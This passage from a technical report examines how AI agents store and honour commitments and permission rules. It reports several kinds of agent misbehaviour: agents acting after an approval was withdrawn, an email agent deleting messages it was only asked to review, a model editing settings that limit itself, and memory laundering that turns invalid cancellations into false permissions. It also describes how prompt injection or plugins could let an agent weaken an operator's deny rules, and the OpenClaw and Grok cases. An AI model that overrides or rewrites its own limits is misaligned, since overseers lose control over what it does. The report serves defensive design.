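| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 37% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 9% | 0% |

Naming the creditor reduced unauthorised releases from 64% to 10% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 58% to 19% for GPT-6 Luna. But it made overrides more common for most models, because the store still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled it. Adding the commitment's status fixed this for every model except Llama, whose behaviour depended little on who had said what.

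### A ledger that the agent keeps itself

Nobody supplies a perfectly accurate store in a real deployment, so Wei and colleagues gave five models a ledger to maintain. They left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had made no overrides to correct. One tool adds a promise and the name of the person the agent owes it to. Another changes a promise's status to open, released, done or on hold, with optional fields for who caused the change and a note. The software shows the model the ledger after every new message. The researchers wrote the first entry and told the model to record every promise and change, but did not say who may release a promise.

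Keeping a ledger nearly eliminated overrides in four of the five models, but they also used it to record invalid releases. With no policy, when someone without standing told them to cancel a promise, they recorded it as released in 42% to 85% of runs and usually acted on that record. Gemma's unauthorised releases, after subtracting forgetting, rose from 11% to 55%.

| Model | Overrides without and with the ledger, no policy | Invalid releases recorded, without and with a policy | Correct runs, policy alone | Correct runs, policy and ledger |
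|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% → 6% | 67% → 46% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% → 0% | 77% → 1% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% → 4% | 84% → 14% | 59% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% → 24% | 85% → 68% | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% → 0% | 42% → 0% | 49% | 83% |

Combining the ledger with the policy gave the best results for all five models, but the improvement over the policy alone was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty only for GPT-6 Luna. The policy specifies who can cancel a commitment, and the ledger keeps a record of cancellations. A model with only the policy may therefore lose track of a valid cancellation by Alice, while one with only the ledger may record an invalid cancellation by Bob. Even with both, Llama recorded more than two thirds of invalid releases.

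Like any commitment store that the agent can freely edit, the ledger accepts whatever status the model submits, even if the model hasn't followed the policy. The model also fills in who caused the change. Bob can therefore cancel Alice's promise through the agent, much as the fraudulent supplier could cancel the spending limit.

The store could enforce the rule instead. A chat platform records which account posted each message, so the ledger's software could take the speaker's identity from the platform and reject a release from anyone outside St(*c*). The model would still have to interpret vague messages and could miss a valid release, but misreading Bob would no longer cancel Alice's booking. When in doubt, the model could put the promise on hold and ask Alice, though she will still have no room if she doesn't answer by Friday.

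A few designs already put such conditions into the protocol. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, a change to an agreed task takes effect only when both parties accept it, and ending the commitment requires authority under its terms. An agent also cannot restart a discharged commitment. In the chat channel, a similar rule for released promises would stop Bob from reviving Alice's request. He could still ask for the room himself, but the assistant would then owe the booking to him, and he could cancel it. The tests of this mechanism measure task performance and recovery from failures, but not the rate of wrongful releases.

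### Cancellations that never take effect

Even if the assistant recognises that Alice is allowed to cancel, her cancellation has to reach the stored record and then the software that acts on it. Research on permissions shows how this can fail. A permission lifts a restriction, so withdrawing the permission should restore the restriction.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a case from February 2026 in which an email agent deleted more than two hundred messages that its owner had only asked it to review. The owner had told it to confirm before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when its software compressed the context.

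To measure such failures, Cerruti and colleagues had one model read a company's messages and maintain a memory of who was allowed to do what. A second model then handled requests using only that memory. In one example, a buyer may spend up to 6,000 dollars on lunches and coffee from a supplier, and the approver later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record, which has no authority to change the permission, then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory model treats this as a new permission, and the second model places a 6,000-dollar order for refreshments.

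When the seven memory models read the whole history at once, the second model carried out at most 2.5% of unauthorised requests in any field. When the memory models instead updated a structured memory message by message, without rereading the history, the memory wrongly permitted 25.9% of unauthorised requests in procurement, 10.5% in cybersecurity and 45.4% in finance. The second model acted on these false permissions in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one, the second model carried out the unauthorised request in 1 of 390 trials. Making the second model more careful would probably help little, since everything in its memory indicates that the action is allowed.

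Some of the errors came from people repeating old permissions. In procurement histories that were otherwise the same, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when nobody restated a superseded permission, and for 17.5% when messages restated it twice. Other errors, especially in cybersecurity, came from failed updates. The software gave the memory model two attempts to save a change in the right format. If both failed, it kept the old record, so a permission that someone had withdrawn stayed in force. A safer design might suspend the permission until the update succeeds, though this would block some legitimate work.

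The agents' own records also caused problems. When Cerruti and colleagues fed the acting model's log of decisions back into the history, the memory models created 171 permission records that cited only the log, compared with 4 in a control group that received neutral messages instead.

Most of the defences that Cerruti and colleagues tried had drawbacks. Accepting only permissions whose cited sources all had the authority to grant them cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. Telling the memory model to record only permissions from authorised approvers worked well in procurement and finance. In cybersecurity, it nearly doubled unauthorised actions, to 20.4%, because the model produced more malformed updates. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three blocks of messages reduced unauthorised actions to 7% or less in every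 field, with little or no loss of legitimate ones. However, it required up to three times as much input, and new errors could appear soon afterwards. In one procurement test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The companies and their histories were again synthetic, and no attacker was involved.

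An agent can correctly remember an approval that no longer holds. Santos-Grueiro tested agents on tasks in which the owner withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, after the agent had started work. When the agents were not told of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In many of these runs the agent had no way to find out about the change. But the agent could have seen 14 of the 36 changes through its ordinary tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

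Giving the agents a tool for checking the approval's status helped only if they used it. GPT checked after the approval changed in 34 of 36 runs and made 2 unauthorised changes, while Sonnet checked in 12 and made 22. Ordinary performance tests can miss this problem. On three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the agent's first change to the database. Four of the five models still made the change every time, and the official scoring gave them full marks because it depends only on the final state of the database.

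The more reliable remedy is to have the service that performs the action check the approval in the same step. In a set of coding tasks, agents running on GPT, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet tried to publish software after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. A release service that checked only the state of the code published all 12 versions. One that also checked the permission published none, and in 11 of 12 runs the agents instead published to a test site they had separate approval to use, as their instructions suggested. For Alice's room, the booking service would check that the promise is still open when it books the room.

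This is harder if one system stores the approval and another carries out the action. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation. The approval service issues it for one exact action, and the other service uses it up when it acts. If the owner withdraws the approval in between, the reservation remains valid until it expires. This delay can be short. When the two services ran on separate cloud machines and sixteen workers acted on different targets, every action finished within a window of 300 milliseconds.

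## Settings changed by the model and by staff: OpenClaw and Grok

The ledger in the team-chat experiment accepted whatever status the model wrote into it. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, had a similar weakness. The owner's restrictions on the agent are stored in its settings, outside the model, but until April 2026 the model could change some that only the owner should have controlled.

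Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also takes its standing instructions from text stored outside the model. An xAI employee changed that text without permission in February 2025, and someone the company did not name made another unauthorized change in May. The model made neither change.

### A settings tool for the agent

OpenClaw's owners might want to change some settings casually, such as which model the agent uses or whether it answers every message in a group chat. An owner who is away from the computer can ask for such a change in a message more easily than edit a file. The agent probably had a tool for changing settings because it was convenient, since the developers still let it change settings of this kind after they fixed the flaw.

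The settings also held restrictions on the agent, including limits on the commands it could run. Two barriers protected these restrictions: only the owner could use the tool, and a guard refused any change the model requested to a setting on a protected list.

The first barrier keeps strangers away from the tool but doesn't stop prompt injection, which works through the owner's own agent. The guard was meant to stop those attacks. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes the guard as the explicit boundary between the model and the operator. It adds that OpenClaw does not treat the model as trusted, so a request from the model doesn't prove that the owner wants the change.

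The list left out many sensitive settings, so a misled model could change the owner's restrictions. These changes in OpenClaw survived a restart, so misleading the model once would have been enough, as with the cancelled spending limit. The advisories describe what a misled model could have done, not an actual attack. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a related flaw, which Microsoft patched in August 2025. According to The Stack, a GitHub researcher found that Copilot could be manipulated through outside text.

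### How the list fell behind

The developers kept the list by hand. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an earlier advisory dated 25 April, covers the first repair, in version 2026.4.20. The developers added the missing settings they knew of and extended the guard to settings for individual agents, which override the general ones. The advisory of 5 May covers a second repair, in version 2026.4.23, which was needed because the software's settings had grown beyond the list and some were still unprotected. If the version numbers are dates, the second repair came three days after the first.

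The second flaw was more serious. VulnCheck's *Unsafe Config Mutation via Gateway Tool Denylist Bypass* rates it 7.7 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for the first on the same scale, and classifies it as "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", a standard category of software weakness.

More careful upkeep of the list of protected settings would probably not have solved the problem. The agent can change any setting that isn't on the list, so the dangerous settings are those that need protection but haven't been listed. When the developers add a feature with a new sensitive setting, the agent can change that setting from the first day until someone adds it to the list.

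If each new version adds five sensitive settings and the developers remember to list each one 90% of the time, the chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. After ten versions it is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%, unless someone goes back to look for omissions. These numbers are invented, but at any fixed rate of forgetting, an omission becomes more likely as the software adds sensitive settings.

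Suppose the developers instead list the settings that the agent may change, and call that list *A*. The dangerous settings are then those in both *P* and *A*. A new setting belongs to neither *D* nor *A* until someone classifies it, so the agent can change it under the old rule but not under the new one. Under the new rule, a sensitive setting is exposed only if a developer adds it to *A* by mistake, not if a developer forgets to classify it.

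The two lists also differ in how people discover omissions. If a harmless setting is missing from the permitted list, an owner soon complains that the agent can't change it, and such complaints are regular. When the protected list omits a sensitive setting, everything works normally until a researcher or an attacker finds the gap.

### What OpenClaw put in its place

After the second repair, the guard let the agent change only a narrow group of prompt and model settings, plus the settings that control when it responds to mentions. The guard rejected any other change before the request reached the part of the software that writes settings.

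A list of permitted changes still fails to protect the owner if it includes unsafe ones. The new guard would not have protected a spending limit written into a prompt that the agent could edit. Switching to a weaker model could also make the agent easier to mislead next time. Deciding which rule changes an agent can safely accept is harder than deciding which kind of list to keep.

By October 2026, OpenClaw's settings tool could read settings but no longer write them, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. To make a lasting change, an agent now sends a request through a separate tool. The software translates the request into one of a fixed set of operations, applies the permissions of the current run, and checks again just before acting that the authority still holds. The last check resembles the remedy Santos-Grueiro tested for approvals withdrawn partway through a task.

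In restricted runs, a person must approve the model's requests to change settings, but with full access, which can be the default, the model can make permitted changes without approval. The owner has then approved a class of changes in advance, and a misled model can still request any change in that class. For agents that handle untrusted content, OpenClaw recommends blocking both the settings tool and the tool that schedules jobs to run after a conversation ends.

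The guard also covers only one route to the settings. OpenClaw warns that plugins run inside the same program as the rest of its software and that owners should treat them as trusted code. A sample configuration gives a personal agent full access and no sandbox, so nothing isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer. An agent with that access may be able to change its restrictions without using the settings tool.

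### Two changes to Grok's prompt

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot, and users don't normally see it. xAI (2026) lists system prompts among the safeguards in its risk management framework because they tell its models which requests to refuse. Anyone who can edit the prompt can therefore weaken a safeguard.

The first unauthorised change came in February 2025, within days of the release of Grok 3, when an employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. eWeek reported that users on X, Musk's social network, found the instruction by getting Grok to print its instructions. VentureBeat credits the discovery to screenshots from an account that posts about AI and law.

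One employee's edit reached the public, and Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the employee acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". But eWeek also reports him as saying that code reviewers missed the change. Both statements can be true if reviewers looked over the code but nobody had to approve the wording.

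Babuschkin said that xAI reverted the instruction as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. He thought the episode showed the system "working as it should", because users could see the prompt. But they could see it only after it had begun to affect Grok's answers, and only because someone asked.

The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. This time, people could tell that something was wrong without seeing the prompt. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* journalist, was among those who posted screenshots.

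xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also acknowledged that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's code review for prompts. xAI did not explain how. In terms of the four powers over a stored commitment, xAI had a procedure for approving changes, but at least one person could apply a change without going through it.

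The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok had also produced replies questioning the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. To find out, an outsider would need the exact prompt in use when Grok produced those replies, not just the current one, and a reason to believe that the record was complete.

### Three promises

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

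xAI began publishing Grok's prompt at once, but the public copy soon became unreliable. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and in its explanation xAI quoted a line from the prompt that told Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that the line had never appeared in the published history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he attributes the gap to xAI updating the public copy by hand and suggests automatic updates instead. Publication worked better later that month, when xAI changed the prompt because Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and Willison could link to the exact edit.

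In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, still said that xAI regularly released the full text of its prompts. The updates seem to have stopped around then. xAI's list of public repositories shows that it updated three of them in September 2026, but last updated the one for prompts on 18 November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) puts the last update in December 2025. xAI may have left its prompts unchanged for ten months, but it had changed them repeatedly in 2025. In April 2026 Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

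It is less clear what happened to the review of prompt changes. In the safeguards and security sections of its framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI promises to limit each employee's access to what the job requires and lists insiders among the threats to plan for. Those sections contain no rule that a second person must approve a prompt change, and no commitment to publish prompts. xAI may well require a second person's approval internally, but users cannot confirm this.

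The written framework still includes monitoring through automated alerts, reports from employees and users, and a watch on public comments on X, but it does not mention a round-the-clock team. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. That finding covers more than monitoring, however, and people who watch for bad answers might work elsewhere in the company. xAI also did not respond to the institute's survey.

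### What publication can catch

AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, written just after the May incident, argues for publishing a chatbot's prompt. Editing the prompt is the quickest way to bias the chatbot, since retraining a model takes weeks or months and involves many people. If the prompt is public, an employee or executive cannot change it to bias the chatbot without everyone knowing.

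This is true only if the public copy is the one in use. Someone who gets around a company's review to change the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy. If employees copy the text by hand, the public version would have looked normal on 14 May, and users would still have had to work out the problem from Grok's replies. Automatic publication would fix this if the person making the change couldn't switch it off.

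Asking the chatbot for its instructions is a weak substitute. Grok produced a text that seemed to explain its fixation on South Africa, but AI Futures Project warns that the model may have made it up. In July 2025 a user reported that the most expensive version of Grok would not show its prompt. Willison first thought the restriction was deliberate, then noted that it might be a display error.

A company could also publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures Project responds that regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, and that protecting whistleblowers would help to expose such lies. This seems right for deliberate deception, but it helps less against neglect. A repository that nobody has updated since November can be useless even if it contains no false statement.

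Publishing instructions has an advantage over internal review when the company wants the change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes users' criticism of a July 2025 instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and attributes the instruction to xAI rather than a rogue employee. A second reviewer at xAI would presumably have approved the instruction because the company wanted it, and outsiders could object only because they knew about it.

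A company that publishes its prompts in full can still train a bias into the model, so AI Futures Project also wants companies to publish the specifications they train their models to follow. Some people suspected that the South Africa instruction came through one of Grok's tools rather than the prompt, in which case publishing the prompt would not have revealed it.

### Different editors need different controls

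Preventing the model from writing settings addresses the flaw in OpenClaw. It would not have helped with Grok. The new instructions arrived where xAI's own instructions belong, so the model would have followed them even if it had been immune to prompt injection. The table compares three measures, assuming each works as designed.

| Measure | A misled model changes OpenClaw's settings | One employee changes Grok's prompt | xAI decides to change Grok's prompt |
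|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot write settings | prevents it | no effect | no effect |
| A second person must approve | prevents it if the owner spots the problem | prevents it if the reviewer spots the problem | little effect |
| The text in use is published automatically | reveals it afterwards | reveals it afterwards | reveals it afterwards |

The value of discovering a change afterwards depends on what the instructions control. xAI could restore Grok's prompt and apologise, and most of the damage was to its reputation. But if someone removes a purchasing agent's spending limit overnight, a public record of the change does little to help after the agent has spent the money.

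Publishing a prompt also lets customers read the current instructions without showing them who can change those instructions later. To rule out the worst case, as the strong borrowers in Li's model needed to, xAI would have to show that its software rejects any prompt that a second person hasn't approved. A written policy is not enough, since someone bypassed xAI's existing review process in May.

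Enforced approval can delay urgent fixes, and companies sometimes need to fix a prompt within minutes. One compromise would be to let any authorised employee restore the last approved version without a second person's approval, but require that approval for new wording. This would not have slowed the February repair, since xAI only had to remove the added instruction. Repairs would be slower when the approved version is itself the problem, as with Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, which required new text to fix. An employee could also misuse the shortcut by restoring a version from before an important safeguard was added, so the software should allow a return only to the most recent approved text.

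## Which rule changes a coding agent can safely accept

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads and edits a programmer's files, runs commands and fetches web pages. Its permission rules often change during a task because the programmer keeps approving new kinds of commands. Nobody can hold a review for every change, so the software needs a test to tell safe changes from unsafe ones.

### How the rules work

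Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching action run, an ask rule makes the software request approval first, and a deny rule blocks the action. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A deny rule for all Amazon cloud commands therefore also blocks a harmless command that lists files, even if a narrower allow rule permits it. The software enforces the rules itself, so instructions in the model's context cannot override them.

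A deny rule for a command matches only the command's text, so an agent can sometimes run the same program by wording the command differently. For stronger protection, Anthropic recommends a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that commands can reach, however the agent words them.

Anthropic describes four settings files for Claude Code that apply to different people and projects, plus settings that an organisation can manage centrally. An administrator might forbid uploads across the company, a programmer might deny access to a folder of passwords, and a project team might allow its usual test command. Claude Code combines these rules, and a deny rule from any source blocks the action.

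### Deciding a request and changing the rules

When Claude Code asks to run a test, the programmer can approve that one command or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The second option also saves an allow rule for future sessions, so it uses the amendment channel.

Programmers often delegate answering these requests to tools such as a security plugin, an approval service their team runs, or a phone app. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that in Claude Code and several other agents, a party trusted only to answer requests could also weaken the operator's rules.

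A deny rule, like the purchasing agent's spending limit, offers little protection if the party it restricts can edit it. Software designers have long separated the power to approve or deny requests from the power to change the rules. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, lets users create a role only with permissions they already hold.

### What has to stay true

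Fei and colleagues state the goal as a condition on the whole history of the rules. Let *R*₀ be the operator's original rules and *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on the rules after each change. Let *M*(*R*) be the set of actions that at least one check refuses under the rules *R*. The system is safe if

*M*(*R*ₜ) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀)

for every *t*, whatever changes the other parties request and in whatever order. In words, every action that the operator's original rules denied stays denied after any sequence of changes.

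The definition covers every check that uses the rules, including the sandbox. This matters because the same change can affect different checks differently. If deny rules always override allow rules, adding an allow rule never unblocks anything that a deny rule covers. But a sandbox may refuse all network addresses except those on a list, so each address added to the list shrinks the set of denied actions. Software therefore can't tell whether a change is safe just from whether it adds or removes a rule.

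The condition doesn't protect ask rules, since a party that answers requests can approve those actions anyway. The operator may still want those rules back the next morning, when no one else is answering requests. For changes that outlast the session, Fei and colleagues give a stricter condition that forbids moving any action from "deny" to "ask" or "allow", or from "ask" to "allow".

### When nobody records who wrote a rule

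Suppose an operator denies the agent access to the folder of passwords. A testing plugin adds a rule that denies publishing the software while any test is failing. The denied set is now {passwords, publishing}. Later all the tests pass, and the plugin sends a request to delete its rule.

If the settings file stores each rule as a plain line of text, the software cannot determine who wrote the rule against publishing. The operator might have started with these two rules, and then deleting one would break the safety condition. The software therefore has to reject the deletion, even though the request is legitimate.

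Fei and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A system that can read the current rules but has no record of their authors is safe if and only if it accepts a change *u* only when

*M*(*u*(*R*)) ⊇ *M*(*R*).

If no accepted change shrinks the denied set, everything in *M*(*R*₀) stays denied. For the converse, suppose that under some rules *R* the system would accept a change that shrinks the denied set. An operator who started with *R* would then lose a restriction, and the system cannot detect this case. Therefore, no safe system with the same information can accept more changes.

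The drawback is that restrictions accumulate. The testing plugin can block publishing but never unblock it, so the operator has to delete the rule by hand. The system can still accept the removal of a redundant rule, for example if another rule already denies everything it covers. But checking whether one rule covers another can be difficult. The problem is coNP-hard when rules mix two or more kinds of wildcard (symbols that stand for unspecified text), so probably no method is fast in every case.

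### When each rule has a recorded author

Now suppose the software labels every rule with the party that wrote it. Let *R*_c be the rules that party *c* wrote. The software can then accept a change from party *e* whenever

*M*(*u*(*R*)_c) ⊇ *M*(*R*_c) for every party *c* other than *e*.

Each party can lift only its own restrictions. In the example, the operator's rules still deny access to the passwords without the plugin's rule, so the software accepts the deletion of that rule.

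| The plugin asks to | No record of authors | Authors recorded |
|---|---|---|
| delete its own rule against publishing | refuse | accept |
| delete the operator's rule on passwords | refuse | refuse |
| add a rule against deleting files | accept | accept |

The software has to compare each party's rules separately. A weaker test might accept a deletion if only the plugin's own rules block the actions that the deletion would allow. The plugin could then remove the operator's password rule by adding a copy of it, deleting the original, and then deleting the copy. The test would accept the first deletion because the copy still blocks the folder, and the second because only the plugin's rule then blocks the folder. The separate comparison rejects the first deletion because the operator's own rules would then deny less.

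The labels protect one party's rules from another only if the two parties have different labels. If the software uses one label for the operator and another for all plugins, the operator's rules are safe from the plugins, but a careless plugin can delete the restrictions that a security plugin added. Fei and colleagues prove that no test based on shared labels can prevent this while still letting each plugin undo its own rules.

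Labels also let the software remove an uninstalled plugin's rules without the risk of deleting an identical rule that the operator wrote. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, labels each extension's rules and removes exactly those rules when the extension stops. System R, an early database system, used the same idea decades before AI agents by letting only the person who had granted a privilege revoke it.

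A record of authors is useful only if the parties it describes can't edit it and every change passes through the test. The ledger in the team-chat experiment would fail the first condition because the model itself filled in who had caused each change. Labels also can't protect a sandbox that uses a list of permitted addresses. Adding an address opens the connection for everybody, even if another party wanted it closed, so the software must refuse the addition or take the list from a file that no other party can change.

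### Thirteen designs and a repair

Fei and colleagues checked the theory against thirteen permission designs in ten agent systems. They predicted whether each design would preserve the operator's restrictions, using three facts: what other parties may change, how each check combines matching rules, and whether the software records authors. All thirteen predictions were correct. Five designs preserved the restrictions and seven didn't. In the last one, the permission check preserved them but the sandbox didn't.

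The researchers ran nine of the designs and checked the other four against their source code or policy model. They had to study the software to establish the three facts, so a correct prediction is less surprising than it would be for an unexamined system. The best evidence is the five predictions they wrote down before running the software.

If later rules override earlier ones, a saved "always allow" answer can override a deny rule that the operator wrote first. The software can prevent this by ranking saved answers no higher than any deny rule, or by saving permission only for the exact action it asked about. Saving a broader rule is convenient but safe only with that ranking.

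For Claude Code, Fei and colleagues built a repair that tests every rule change at the single step where the software applies and saves it. The repair rejects any change that could make a check deny less. It also rejects the answer that came with the change, because carrying out only part of that answer would mean acting on a decision nobody made. The repair preserved the operator's restrictions in every attack they tried, and the same test did so in 20,000 simulated runs. A simpler test that protected only the deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the simulated runs.

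The repair seems to cause users little trouble. Of 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's community marketplace, 253 could answer permission requests. Only two of those sent rule changes with their answers, and both would keep working after the repair. Until developers adopt such a test, operators can put important deny rules in the centrally managed settings, which no answer to a permission request can change.

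### Tighten freely, loosen with approval

Other designs adopt a similar rule for practical reasons. They let restrictions tighten at once but require approval to loosen them. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), one of the thirteen designs, a language model writes a list of permitted actions for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. A separate program, which uses logic rather than a language model, then compares the old and new lists. If the new list permits nothing that the old one blocked, the change takes effect. Otherwise it needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions.

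On AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first list of permissions, which the model wrote before it read any outside text, alone cut the rate to 2.5%. Careful approval didn't contribute, because the approver in that test accepted every request to loosen the rules. When a person reviewed the first list and every later expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, or about three a day for an agent that updates its list fifty times a day.

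Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, applies the same asymmetry to a company's staff. Either of two designated officers can lower a ceiling or remove a permission immediately and notify others afterwards, but both must sign before a ceiling is raised. Goujon's reason is that refusing by default "creates no new security risk". *ARC-2* (2026) argues that a restriction is easy to reverse, but the harm from too much authority may not be. It lets a sustained improvement in an agent's performance trigger a review of the agent's authority, but never an automatic increase. Both papers offer proposals and report no measurements.

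It can be hard to tell whether a change tightens or loosens a rule. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, requires the owner to confirm with a fingerprint or face scan before raising the budget or clearing the list of approved payment addresses. An empty list presumably lets the agent pay anyone, so clearing it would loosen the rule, even though deleting approved addresses sounds like a restriction.

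Tightening the rules can also make an agent less available, a drawback these designs accept. If one false alarm can halt the agent and two managers need a day to lift the halt, an attacker can keep the agent idle by triggering one false alarm a day. Goujon proposes tracking how restrictions affect availability, which would at least reveal the problem.

### A ceiling that the agent cannot raise

Approval to loosen a rule is only as good as the approver. Some designs therefore fix an outer limit that nothing the agent does can move. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give each agent a ceiling *B*, the set of effects that the user has authorised at most. If the software proposes to give the agent the authority *P*, the agent receives only the part that lies within the ceiling:

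*P* ∩ *B*.

Suppose the purchasing agent has a ceiling of 200 dollars per order and a current limit of 100. The limit can fall at any time, and it can rise to 150 if the agent meets conditions the company set in advance. A proposal to raise the limit to 250 would raise it only to 200. Only a new grant from the company can raise the ceiling.

The conditions for a higher limit might include a record of successful orders. Zhang and Zhang warn against treating this record as a security measure, because the agent helps produce it. A thousand correct orders are weak evidence of how the agent will respond to a fraudulent invoice. The company should therefore assume that an attacker can get the limit raised to 200, and choose the ceiling with that in mind.

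Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can take its effects beyond the ceiling, provided the software checks every effect, correctly identifies what each action could do, and is beyond the agent's control. Their design also suspends the agent's authority if the agent changes in a way the user didn't agree to, such as switching to a different model. They haven't tested how often these suspensions would interrupt useful work. A high ceiling offers little protection, but lowering it makes the agent go back to the user more often.

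In *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, Hossain and Mahmud (2026) tested a simpler boundary, which puts certain settings out of reach of the agent's settings tool. They had seen an agent add the user's home directory to the places where it was allowed to write after it was asked to create a new file. In their tests, GPT-5.6 Luna saved a change to its own limits on 25 of 72 ordinary requests. When six such settings were out of the tool's reach, the models tried to change at least one of them in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded.

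Instructions in the prompt did much worse. An instruction that named the six settings stopped every request that used those names, but it made no clear difference when the user described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same network. The model attempted the forbidden change in 10 of 36 such cases with the instruction and 8 of 36 without it.

For five of the six settings, the tool refuses every change, even one that would tighten the limit, because it cannot always determine whether a new value is narrower or wider. The owner has to edit the file directly to change them. Like OpenClaw's later guard, the tool also refuses changes to any setting that isn't on a permitted list. The protection covers only this tool, so an agent that can run arbitrary commands could still rewrite the file.

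### Why promises are different

Shi and colleagues call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions. This reasoning works for prohibitions, since an agent that does nothing complies with all of them, but it fails for promises to act, which an agent breaks by doing nothing.

Suppose the purchasing agent has ordered paper and promised to pay the supplier 80 dollars on Friday. Someone could cancel the promise, lower the spending limit to 50 dollars, or suspend all payments until Monday. Each change would leave the supplier unpaid on Friday, but each would pass the test *M*(*u*(*R*)) ⊇ *M*(*R*) because none permits a new action.

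The safe direction depends on whom the commitment protects:

| Change | Effect on what the agent may do | Who may lose | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the spending limit to 150 | more | the company | the company's |
| Cancel the promise to pay 80 | no more than before | the supplier | the supplier's |
| Cancel a promise to keep the supplier's prices secret | more | the supplier | the supplier's |
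| Promise another supplier 80 | no more, but it must now pay | the company | the company's |

To solve this problem, the label has to name the party that the commitment protects, rather than the party that wrote it. The company's own agent wrote the promise, so a rule that lets each party remove what it wrote would let the company cancel it. When the commitment is a promise, the protected party is the creditor, who already has the power to release the agent. A party could then weaken only those commitments that protect nobody but itself.

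Even then, the company can make a promise impossible to keep without changing the promise itself. Lowering the limit to 50 changes a restriction that protects the company, but it also blocks the promised payment of 80. The store would have to refuse the lower limit or exempt payments that the company already owes. For a single payment, the store only has to compare the amount with the limit. But if the agent has promised three payments of 80 and the account holds only 200, it can keep any two of the promises but not all three, so the store has to check them together.

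A ceiling on the agent's authority doesn't help the supplier either, because it only limits what the agent can do and doesn't ensure that it pays. The company could instead reserve the money by storing a rule that denies any other payment that would take the account below 80. This turns part of the promise into a prohibition, so the earlier tests apply, with the supplier as the protected party. The agent might still fail to pay, but it could no longer spend the reserved money on something else.

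The company also needs to be able to stop a misbehaving agent without waiting for every creditor to agree. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes separate rights to restrict an agent and to restore its powers. Restrictions that address a specified risk would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, while restoring powers would need new evidence and independent approval. It also recommends that researchers specify whose service suffers when someone weakens a control, which also matters when someone tightens one.

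For the purchasing agent, a reasonable compromise is to let the company halt payments immediately but keep the debt of 80 in the store until the supplier is paid or releases it, so that the supplier faces a delay instead of a loss. This works less well for a promise with a hard deadline, such as renewing an insurance policy before midnight. Halting that payment overnight does the same damage as cancelling it, so the company would need someone who can make the payment manually.

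## An agent drafts the rules and a person approves them: a data-sharing study

When a coding agent asks to loosen a rule, a programmer can usually read the request at a glance. Other rules run to many lines, and an agent may write the whole draft for a person to approve. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines this arrangement in dataspaces, networks where organisations exchange data under agreements that software enforces.

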